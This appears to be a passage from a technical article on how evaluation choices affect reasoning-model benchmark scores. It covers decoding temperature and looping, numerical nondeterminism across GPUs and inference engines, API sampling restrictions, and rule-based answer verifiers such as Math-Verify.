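| Study | Models | Length of responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | instruction-tuned models | roughly 65 to 150 tokens on GSM8K | greedy higher |
| Bangera and Gupta | one small instruction-tuned model | about 180 tokens | greedy higher by 3 points on average |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | nine small reasoning models | up to 32,768 tokens | higher temperatures better |

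Length on its own should favour greedy decoding, because each sampled token is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each one has a 0.1% chance of ruining the response. A response of 140 tokens would survive 87% of the time, and a response of 10,000 tokens would almost never survive. Sampled reasoning models do finish long responses correctly, so most of their mistakes must be recoverable. They learn, through rewards or imitation, to check their work and start again. A top-p of 0.9 also removes the least probable tokens, which Song and colleagues left in.

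The difference might instead have come from question difficulty, since the AIME is far harder than GSM8K. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew 1,024 responses per question from Qwen3-4B at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, on benchmarks that included both years of the AIME. They apparently switched on the model's optional thinking mode, which produces long reasoning, only for a separate comparison. Average accuracy was nearly identical at every temperature, so low temperatures don't seem to be harmful on hard questions when the responses are fairly short.

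Their other main finding was that the model solved different hard questions at different temperatures. In one example, it solved an AIME problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. This difference is weak evidence, because a model with a success rate of 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures would fail every attempt at 0.9 about one time in seven. Questions solved this rarely also have almost no effect on pass@1.

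The combination of a reasoning model and long responses therefore fits the evidence better than length or difficulty alone, but none of these experiments varied model type and response length separately while holding the questions and sampling settings fixed. A more direct explanation for why greedy decoding harms these models also accounts for the differences among them.

### Looping at low temperature

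In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens) at least 20 times.

Every model looped at low temperature, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. Small models looped most. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model looped in 76% of its responses at low temperature, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter one. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B is also a reasoning model, so long reasoning alone doesn't make greedy decoding fail. Several instruction-tuned models looped little, which fits the GSM8K results above.

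A looping response normally reaches the token limit without a final answer and scores zero. Looping still lowers the score by much less than the looping rate, because models loop mostly on questions they would often get wrong anyway. The researchers ranked problems by accuracy at temperature 0.8 and found that, under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of responses to the hardest third and 13% of responses to the easiest third. A model can therefore loop on three quarters of its responses but lose no more than the 15 points in the temperature sweep.

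The researchers trace looping to errors in learning. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the extra loops must come from differences between the two. They propose two ways these differences could cause loops.

#### An easy step next to a hard one

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training texts restate a known fact with probability $p$ and otherwise make progress. The step that makes progress depends on the problem, and there are $n$ equally common possibilities. A student that can't tell which one applies can still learn how common each step is. It gives restating the fact a probability of $p$, and each of the $n$ useful steps a probability of $(1-p)/n$. Greedy decoding then restates the fact whenever

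$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p$ at 0.3, the greedy student restates a fact as soon as it can't distinguish between three useful steps, since each gets a probability of only 0.7/3, or about 0.23. Restating a fact leaves it in almost the same position, so it makes the same choice again and never makes progress, even though the training texts did so 70% of the time. The researchers call this risk aversion.

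To test the idea, they trained a small, 85-million-parameter transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to navigate a simple maze. The start leads to a junction with five paths, one of which ends at the goal. The training examples were walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Returning to the start is easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the junction is hard. With greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of mazes, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random. On mazes with shorter paths, where the right choice was easier to learn, this looping almost disappeared.

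#### Small errors that persist

In a second version of the maze, the training walks chose among the five paths at random and returned to the start only after reaching a wrong end. The model only had to learn to give each path a probability of 20%. After training, it gave some paths a few percentage points more than others, and it tended to favour the same paths each time it returned to the junction. Under greedy decoding, these small differences led it to try the same one or two paths repeatedly, and it reached the goal in 44% of mazes. At the positive temperatures tested, it reached the goal in about 99%.

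The path the model ranked second was also the same on consecutive visits 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never took that path, so the model copying its own earlier choices can't explain this repetition. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to favour paths not yet tried, greedy looping disappeared and accuracy reached 100%.

Once either kind of loop starts, it tends to become more likely to continue. In real models, this probability rises as the repeated text accumulates. The researchers reproduced this effect in the first maze by making one training example in a thousand an endless loop. These examples were too rare to change the model's behaviour at the start of a walk, but after several repetitions, its probability of repeating the loop rose towards 1.

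#### Examples from AIME responses

OpenThinker3-1.5B's greedy responses contain loops that resemble both mechanisms. One AIME 2025 problem asks about splitting the letters A to L into six two-letter words, with the letters in each word in alphabetical order. The model counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating how a word is formed until it was repeating one sentence endlessly. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the text from just before the final loop, it continued it with greedy decoding, made substantial progress and didn't get stuck.

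On another problem, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the model reached a contradiction because of an earlier mistake. It started again several times and, as in the second maze, moved forward each time, but it kept making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction.

#### Whether a higher temperature fixes the cause

Raising the temperature lets the model sometimes take less probable steps, so it can leave a loop. It doesn't change the learned probabilities, so any errors in them remain. Small errors hardly matter. In the second maze at temperature 1, the model's walks averaged 29.6 steps, compared with 29.9 for a perfect learner.

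Where the model's errors are large, it remains inefficient even with sampling. In a variant of the first maze whose training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal within the limit in about 72% of mazes, whereas a perfect learner almost always would have. Similarly, on the AIME, the OpenThinker3 students mostly stop looping at high temperatures but still write much longer responses than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap and suggest changing the training instead.

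The mazes show that both mechanisms can produce loops, but not how much each contributes in a full-size model, where a "step" is a stretch of prose and several causes can act together. The experiments on open models are enough for a tester's purposes. Under greedy decoding, loops lower the scores of some reasoning models heavily and others hardly at all. The loops reflect a real weakness in the weights, but users who follow the developer's recommended settings will seldom see them.

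### Developers' advice against greedy decoding

DeepSeek tells users of its R1 models, including those running benchmarks, to set the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, ideally at 0.6, to prevent endless repetition or incoherent text. The settings file distributed with R1's weights, *generation_config.json*, turns sampling on with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Software that reads this file will sample unless the tester overrides it, so a script that doesn't set the temperature may not be running greedily. Pipis and colleagues note that Qwen's page for QwQ-32B also recommends a high enough temperature to avoid looping, even though that model looped less than its students in the comparison.

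The recommended temperature can change from one model to the next. According to Together AI, a company that hosts open models, DeepSeek recommends a temperature and top-p of 1.0 for its newer V4 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning, which these benchmarks test.

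### Models without a temperature setting

Some developers have gone further and no longer let testers choose the decoding settings. Testers reach commercial models through an API, an interface that accepts requests from other programs, and the developer decides which settings it accepts. Claude Opus 4.7, launched on 16 April 2026 according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, rejects any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default. (Top-k limits the choice to the k most probable tokens.) According to Anthropic's migration guide, the same rule applies to later Opus models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* describe similar restrictions.

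| Model | What happens to a request for temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 | the API returns an error |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI does not support the setting |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI supports it only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | the API ignores the value |

Testers therefore can't run a greedy evaluation of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They could run one on GPT-6 Luna, but only by switching off its reasoning, so the result would reflect both changes and would probably understate the model's ability in mathematics. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* doesn't list the sampling settings as restored, and users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also marks temperature and top-p as fixed for one of its models, apparently Kimi K2.6.

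An ignored temperature setting is more dangerous for a tester than an error. In a blog post on the change to Google's Flash models, Schmalbach points out that an old request can remain valid but no longer give its developer the expected control. The test log would then record a temperature of 0 for a response that the engine had sampled. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's own API rejects the setting, but OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, silently ignores it. Testers can't reliably detect an ignored setting by sending the same question twice, because responses can differ even at a genuine temperature of 0.

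A leaderboard that includes these models has to use sampled responses for at least some of its entries. If it keeps greedy decoding for the open models, it compares their single greedy response to each question with random samples from the other models. In the example of models X and Y, scoring X greedily and Y by sampling would put X 26 points ahead, although Y leads by 4 points when both are sampled at temperature 1. Sampling every model avoids this mismatch but requires enough responses to average out the randomness.

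## Why temperature zero does not always give the same output

Even with greedy decoding, a model can give different responses to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses put Feynman's birthplace in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and further differences followed.

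### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Models often run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format whose values between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with steps of about 0.0000001 in this range, both orders give the same result.

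A model's calculations consist largely of long sums, which a GPU divides among many cores. A program called a kernel carries out each operation, and how it divides the work can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the engine processes together. In a large batch, each core can do whole sums for different requests. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum across several cores and then combine the subtotals. Splitting a sum changes where rounding happens, even though the numbers being added are the same.

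The type of GPU can also affect the output, because the software often picks a different kernel for each type. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on three types of Nvidia GPU. The search chose the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix sizes. The GPUs' specialised matrix units also round in undocumented ways that differ between generations. Splitting a model across several GPUs adds another set of subtotals, and a new version of the engine may include new kernels.

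Such small errors change the response only when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair implies a gap of 0.125 between the two tokens' $z$ values, by the formula for the ratio of two probabilities in the previous section. Neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step could have closed the gap.

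Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the two responses usually diverge further. A long chain of thought contains more near-ties between candidate tokens than a short answer, and more steps where a different line of reasoning can change the result.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

A test is repeatable if running it again on the same system gives the same result, and reproducible if a different system also gives that result. Greedy decoding can be repeatable without being reproducible.

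GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the kernels that generate text almost never let that order affect a sum. An engine that receives exactly the same requests in the same batches should therefore return the same responses. Yuan and colleagues give a common explanation for the varying responses, which is that cores add their subtotals as they finish. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because the same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on one GPU, gave exactly the same bits every time.

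On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. An identical request sent a minute later may be processed in a larger batch, with different rounding. Testers with their own machines can avoid this by sending one request at a time, but their results may still differ from another laboratory's.

### One greedy test on twelve systems

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, presented at NeurIPS, Yuan and colleagues measured how much scores can vary between system configurations. They ran two reasoning models and two instruction-tuned models with the vLLM engine and greedy decoding. They ran each test on 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They did this in BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16. The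 table gives the standard deviation of the score across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

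The paper's abstract reports effects as large as a 9% variation in accuracy and a 9,000-token difference in response length. Both figures are standard deviations, so the highest and lowest results are further apart. On the six A100 systems, the Qwen-based DeepSeek model scored between 36.7% and 53.3% on AIME 2024 in BF16, a gap of five questions. In FP32 it scored 43.3% on all six. On four L40S GPUs, its BF16 scores at the three batch sizes had a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so the highest and lowest must have been at least seven questions, or 23 points, apart.

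The length figure is how much the response length for each question varied across the 12 systems, averaged over the questions. Looping probably accounts for part of this variation. If a rounding difference determines whether a response gets stuck in a loop, the same question can produce a few thousand tokens on one system and the full 32,768 on another. The instruction-tuned models, which had a limit of 2,048 tokens, varied by only about 100 to 200 tokens on the same questions.

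In BF16, the Qwen-based DeepSeek model's responses diverged on all 30 AIME questions, with the first difference at about the 46th token on average, while in FP32 none diverged. On LiveCodeBench's hard problems, 24% of the responses still diverged in FP32, but at about token 5,800 on average instead of token 44 in BF16.

For this model, greedy decoding in BF16 is about as unpredictable as sampling. When Hochlehnert and colleagues sampled from the model, its AIME 2024 score had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across ten runs. Running the greedy test on another system is therefore like drawing a new sample, but a tester who runs it only once won't see the variation.

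FP32 removes the variation but does not make the greedy score a better estimate of how often the model succeeds. Sampled at temperature 0.7, the same model averaged about 54% in FP32 over 64 runs, 11 points above its greedy score of 43.3%.

### Different engines, different scores

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) isolated the effect of the inference engine in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. They tested five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. They ran each model on five engines and on Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. All runs used greedy decoding, FP16, one H100 GPU and a batch size of one, and they repeated each run with 12 random seeds. The table shows some of the scores.

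| Engine | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA Diamond | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Qwen3 4B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.5 | 33.3 | 84.2 | 90.8 |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 | 31.8 | 84.2 | 90.5 |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 | 35.9 | 84.5 | 90.5 |
| Ollama | 61.9 | 27.3 | 74.3 | 90.8 |
| SGLang | 78.2 | 31.3 | 84.2 | 90.5 |
| vLLM | 78.3 | 33.8 | 83.9 | 90.5 |

The largest gap, 16.6 points, was between Transformers and Ollama for the DeepSeek model on GSM8K. Even so, Transformers, SGLang and Ollama each gave the same score with all 12 seeds for every model on GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. LMDeploy and vLLM varied for some models, with a standard deviation of up to 2.6 points. Rerunning Ollama would have given the same 61.9% and would not have revealed that other engines scored far higher.

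#### Default settings

The biggest differences came from the engines' default settings. The researchers applied the chat templates themselves, but Ollama added an extra start-of-text token, even with the option meant to leave prompts unchanged. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Removing the extra token raised GSM8K scores by 8.3 points for Llama on Ollama, 7.4 for DeepSeek on Ollama and 4.7 for DeepSeek on LMDeploy. DeepSeek's score on LMDeploy rose to 78.2%, level with llama.cpp and SGLang. Qwen3 4B has no start token in its template, and its scores on the six engines were within 0.4 points of one another.

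Ollama also applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. This can damage mathematical reasoning, which must reuse numbers and symbols. Because of the penalty, the engine may not pick the model's own most probable token, even at temperature 0. Turning the penalty off raised DeepSeek's GSM8K score by 11.7 points. The researchers tested each correction separately, and the two gains for DeepSeek on Ollama add up to more than the 16.6-point gap, so these two defaults could account for all of it.

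Cooper and colleagues found that the Llama 3.2 template inserts the current date, so prompts sent before and after midnight differ. In their experiments, this alone made hardware appear to cause divergence on up to 37.6% of prompts. Comparing the exact tokens each system receives would reveal both the date change and an extra start token.

#### Numerical drift

The engines still give different results when their settings match, because they do the arithmetic differently. Several use prefix caching, which saves the calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them for other prompts that start the same way. The prompt is then processed in pieces, which changes the order of the sums. Switching prefix caching off changed most scores by about a point or less, but raised DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score on Ollama by 3.5 points, or seven questions. Disabling CUDA graphs, a way of launching many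 kernels at once, moved scores by up to 1.5 points.

Pape and colleagues also found a case in LMDeploy where the order in which parallel calculations finish does matter. When two tokens have exactly equal values, its kernel picks the one whose calculation finishes first. Using a fixed rule instead lowered DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score by 3.5 points but hardly affected most other results. None of these numerical changes consistently raised or lowered scores.

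Drift, like prompt wording, has less effect on the total score of a large benchmark. DeepSeek's scores on Transformers, llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM differed by up to 0.3 points on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, but by up to 2.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 4.6 on LiveCodeBench. These scores come from FP16, and drift could well be larger in BF16 because it rounds more coarsely.

Averaging many sampled responses reduces the effect of drift, since rounding pushes individual answers in both directions, but it doesn't correct a harmful default, which affects every sample. When Pape and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test at temperature 0.7, the gaps between engines remained almost as large as with greedy decoding.

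Switching from Transformers to another engine left the order of the five models unchanged in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was on GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by 2.5 points on Transformers but trailed it by 0.5 points on LMDeploy.

#### How often papers name the engine

Readers often can't tell which engine produced a published score. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used a language model to pick out 9,018 whose authors had run open models themselves. Three quarters of these linked to code or a project page, and only 36% of the other 2,257 named the engine.

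Code doesn't always show which software and settings were used either. Of the 6,098 GitHub repositories that the papers linked to, 460 had been deleted or held no code, and another 1,778 had no file listing the software they needed. Even when a repository has this file, it may omit version numbers, and default settings can change between versions.

### Averaged scores on different hardware

The experiments so far mostly used single greedy responses. Hochlehnert and colleagues instead sampled at temperature 0.8 and averaged scores over several seeds on each of five computer clusters with different GPUs and memory. On AIME 2024, the average score differed between clusters by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B, a further-trained version of a DeepSeek model, and by up to 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B.

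Reusing the same seeds on each cluster doesn't remove the sampling noise, because an early rounding difference can change a response, and from then on the random numbers apply to a different text. Some of the spread between averages is therefore due to chance, as in the team's temperature sweep. Chance typically puts 4 or 5 points between the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages. A gap of 6 points is unremarkable, and a gap of 8 is only moderate evidence that the hardware itself affected the score.

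Sun and colleagues changed only the tensor parallelism, the number of GPUs that share the calculations within each layer. Moving from one GPU to two changed the scores of three DeepSeek models by less than 2 points, in no consistent direction. Even with 64 samples per question, differences this small could be chance. Hardware therefore seems to have little systematic effect on a score averaged over many samples, although it can change a single greedy score by many points.

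### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels add up the numbers for a request in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab divided the work the same way for every batch size, which reduced speed by about 20%. The attention step, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, was harder because its sums get longer as the text does. The company split each sum into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces, so a sum over 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

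With these kernels, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel reduced the deterministic time to 42 seconds.

*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) builds on this work and reports reducing the average slowdown from about 62% to 34%. In one test, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. At release, deterministic mode guaranteed identical outputs only on one or two GPUs and did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

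SGLang can also repeat sampled responses exactly, because it generates the random numbers from a seed supplied with each request. The same prompt and seed give the same text even above temperature 0, so a repeatable run doesn't require greedy decoding.

These kernels make output repeatable on one type of GPU, but a different type may still give different text. Running in FP32 nearly solves this, but takes roughly twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each layer to FP32 just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and gave the same AIME score, 43.3%, on all six A100 systems.

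LayerCast reduces rounding differences but does not remove them. Cooper and colleagues ran seven of its matrix multiplications on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, and none gave identical bits on all three. Their system, ReproFuse, chooses the order of additions from the matrix sizes alone and avoids the GPUs' specialised matrix units. With ReproFuse, all seven results were identical on the three GPUs, and it ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It covers the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, but attention runs on the engine's own kernels, so a complete response could still differ.

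Exact repetition helps testers find faults, because any change in the output must then come from something they altered. For scores, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times and reporting the average with error bars if there is enough compute. They recommend FP32 for evaluations that rely on a single greedy run.

### What API users can control

Testers who use only an API can't install batch-invariant kernels or choose the GPU, number format or batch size. They can keep the prompt, token limit and available sampling settings the same, and request a dated model version if the developer offers one. Setting a seed, if the API accepts one, fixes the random numbers used in sampling but doesn't prevent rounding differences.

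A routing service such as OpenRouter can also make outputs vary, because it may send successive requests for the same open model to different companies, each with its own engine and default settings. If the service allows it, testers should choose one provider and switch off automatic fallbacks. Otherwise they need to record which provider answered each request.

Pape and colleagues recommend publishing the exact model name, the date of the test and every setting sent. Some services also return a system fingerprint, a label that changes when the provider alters its set-up. Testers should save it with each response. If it changes during a test, the responses before and after the change may have come from different systems.

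Server traffic changes the batch size, so even a response generated at temperature 0 should be treated as one of several possible responses. Sending each question several times shows how much the answers vary, and spreading the repeats over different hours covers a wider range of traffic. Testers should also save the full responses so that another laboratory can check the marking even if it can never generate the same text.

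## Checking final answers by rule

A verifier has to recognise a correct answer in many forms, which Biderman and colleagues treat as the central difficulty in evaluation. A question in the MATH benchmark asks for the midpoint of (5, 3) and (−3, 6), and its reference answer is (1, 9/2). A model could also correctly write (1, 4.5) or (1.0, 4.5), but a program that compares characters would reject both. Zhang, Li and Fan (2024), in *MARIO Eval*, found that MATH's own marking script rejected (1.0, 4.5). That script and two others from the time agreed with human markers on 86% to 93% of 5,000 MATH answers.

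### The three steps of a rule-based verifier

Math-Verify is an open-source verifier from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Math-Verify*, it extracts the answer from the response, converts it into a SymPy expression and compares that with the reference. Suppose a response to the midpoint question ends with "so x = 1 and y = 4.5, and the midpoint is", followed by (1, 4.5) in a box.

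To extract an answer, the library tries a list of search patterns in order, from very specific answer formats to very general ones. If a pattern matches in several places, the library starts with the last match. The documentation recommends telling models to box their answers and giving the box first priority. With that setting, the library extracts (1, 4.5) and ignores "x = 1" and "y = 4.5".

Next, the library tidies the LaTeX code by removing units, repairing common slips (`\frac13` becomes 1/3) and reducing an equation such as "x = 1" to the number 1. It then converts the code, so the response to the midpoint question becomes (1, 4.5) and the reference becomes (1, 9/2). If a conversion fails, the library tries the next match in the response.

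The library starts with checks that take little compute. The two texts differ, so it compares the pairs element by element. The first elements are both 1, and 4.5 equals 9/2, so the response scores 1. For answers with variables, the library can subtract one expression from the other and test whether the difference simplifies to zero. This symbolic equivalence check can match x² − 2x + 1 with (x − 1)².

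The text "(1, 4.5)" could also mean the interval between 1 and 4.5. The verdict here is the same either way, but on other questions a verifier may choose the wrong type of comparison. Zhang and colleagues' toolkit can use a language model to infer the answer type from the question. The toolkit's rules gave the same verdict as human markers on 97.2% of the MATH answers, and adding the language model raised this to 98.6%.

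### A failure at each step

Each step can fail separately. In *Some wrong cases*, the user xiaobanni (2025) ran 18 pairs of answers and references through an early version of Math-Verify and reported the verdicts that looked wrong. Three of these verdicts show the different kinds of failure.

| Step | Answer | Reference | Verdict | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | (1, 4.5) | (1, 9/2) | rejected | neither text had the dollar signs that mark LaTeX |
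| Conversion | 1 | 2½ | accepted | the library read 2½ as 2 × ½ |
| Comparison | 100/3 | 33.3 | rejected | the library did not round 100/3 to one decimal place |

The extraction failed because Math-Verify looks for most LaTeX only between markers such as dollar signs or inside a box. When xiaobanni added dollar signs and dropped the parentheses, Math-Verify accepted the same two coordinates. The developer explained that finding an answer in unmarked text is very hard for a rule-based program.

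The developer soon fixed how the library reads mixed numbers but decided against rounding automatically. Rounding to the less precise of the two numbers would accept 33.3 for 100/3, but it would also make 0.334 equal to 0.33 and 0.1299 equal to 0.1, so some wrong answers would pass. The library lets testers set the rounding precision themselves, which is safer because they know how precise their reference answers are.

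### Re-marking the Open LLM Leaderboard

These failures distorted a major public ranking. Hugging Face's now-retired Open LLM Leaderboard tested open models on 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems. The prompt included five solved examples, so this wasn't a zero-shot test. Each example ended with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct", and the verifier looked for the model's answer in the same wording.

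Many models did not end their responses the way the examples did. The old verifier found no answer in a response that concluded a man had 5 cars, even though the 5 was in a box. It also failed to convert intervals and percentages, and kept only the 0 from the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0. In the comparison step, it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced this verifier with Math-Verify in February 2025 and re-marked all 3,751 models. Models received credit for 61 more problems on average, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 points on average, probably because algebra answers are often sets or matrices. Some models gained almost 90 points on individual subjects.

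The gains were uneven. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled and Qwen models' more than doubled, because the old verifier had missed so many of their answers. DeepSeek's models typically put answers in a box, which the old verifier couldn't parse. The top 20 in mathematics changed completely. The top four places in the overall ranking stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

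### Three scorers, one set of responses

The May 2026 blog post *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* measures how much extraction and comparison each contribute. Its author sampled eight responses per question from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with thinking mode on, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 30,000 tokens. The prompt told the models to end with a line beginning "Answer:". Three scorers marked the same responses.

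| Scorer | 8B, MATH-500 | 14B, MATH-500 | 8B, AIME 2024 | 8B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the "Answer:" line, compares text | 18.55 | 35.05 | 5.00 | 2.92 |
| Reads the "Answer:" line or a box, compares text | 78.15 | 71.73 | 73.33 | 65.42 |
| Math-Verify | 96.35 | 94.53 | 75.83 | 66.67 |

The smaller model's MATH-500 score varies by 77.8 points depending on how its answers are checked, although its responses never change. Reading the box as well as the "Answer:" line accounts for 59.6 points. Qwen's developers had trained the models to put answers in a box, and the models often did so despite the prompt. Switching from text comparison to Math-Verify accounts for the other 18.2 points, because Math-Verify accepts equivalent answers such as 0.5 for 1/2 and 2√2 for √8.

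Which of the two models ranks higher also depends on the scorer. The 14B model leads by 16.5 points when the scorer reads only the "Answer:" line, trails by 6.4 when it also reads the boxed answer, and trails by 1.8 with Math-Verify.

The post attributes the 18.2 points to symbolic equivalence, but Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, which may account for some of the gain. The AIME results suggest that the effect of extraction is small. AIME answers are integers, so comparing text should be enough, and Math-Verify added only 1 to 3 points across both models and both years. A loss of 18 points is also unusually high for text comparison, since MATH's own script matched human markers on 92.5% of verdicts in Zhang and colleagues' test.

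A tester may not notice which comparison the software uses. PyTorch's parser for MATH answers tests symbolic equivalence if Math-Verify is installed and compares the text if it isn't, so two laboratories could run the same code and get different scores.

#### A change of style that looks like a change in ability

The post uses "base" for Qwen's released reasoning models before the author trained them further with a method called CRISP, not for base models in the usual sense. CRISP teaches a model to imitate the shorter responses it gives when prompted to be concise. On MATH-500, it cut the 8B model's average response from about 4,900 tokens to about 2,050.

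CRISP also made the model write its answers in plainer notation, such as 1/2 instead of LaTeX code for a fraction, and end more often with the requested "Answer:" line and no box.

| Scorer | 8B model before CRISP | After 100 steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the "Answer:" line, compares text | 18.55 | 84.97 | +66.42 |
| Reads the "Answer:" line or a box, compares text | 78.15 | 85.70 | +7.55 |
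| Math-Verify | 96.35 | 93.00 | −3.35 |
| Math-Verify, with a second pass for the "Answer:" line | 96.35 to 97.08 | 96.23 | −0.1 to −0.9 |

A paper that used text comparison could report a gain of 8 or even 66 points from a method designed only to shorten responses. With Math-Verify alone, the same training appears to have lowered accuracy by 3 points, because Math-Verify couldn't extract some answers, such as a name or a single letter, from a plain "Answer:" line. The author added a second pass that puts the text of that line in a box and runs Math-Verify on it. The post gives only an upper limit for how much this raised the original models' scores, so the last row shows a range. With the second pass, training hardly changed the 8B model's accuracy.

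The scorer has to be the same before and after training, and it also has to recognise both styles of answer. Each row of the table applies one scorer consistently, but the first three rows still give misleading changes.

### When the parser hardly matters

On some benchmarks, almost any reasonable parser gives the same score. Bangera and Gupta marked their OLMo-2-1B responses to 200 GSM8K questions with a strict parser, which looked for a number after "The answer is", and a lenient one, which took the last number in the response. Averaged over five training checkpoints, the two scores differed by 0.2 points, with both greedy decoding and sampling. The largest gap at any checkpoint was 0.5 points, or one question. The strict parser scored slightly higher, perhaps because the last number in a response isn't always the answer.

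Every GSM8K answer is a number, so converting and comparing answers is simple. This model also evidently used the expected phrase almost every time. Both conditions are necessary for the rule to score accurately. AIME answers are even simpler, yet Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 5% to 73% when the scorer began to read the boxed answer.

Parser choice matters most when a model ignores the requested format, or when the answers include fractions, roots, sets, intervals or algebraic expressions. MATH-500 includes all of these answer types. A tester can check for formatting problems by counting the responses in which the verifier finds no answer. If that happens in 1% of one model's responses and 15% of another's, comparing their scores makes little sense until someone has read those responses.

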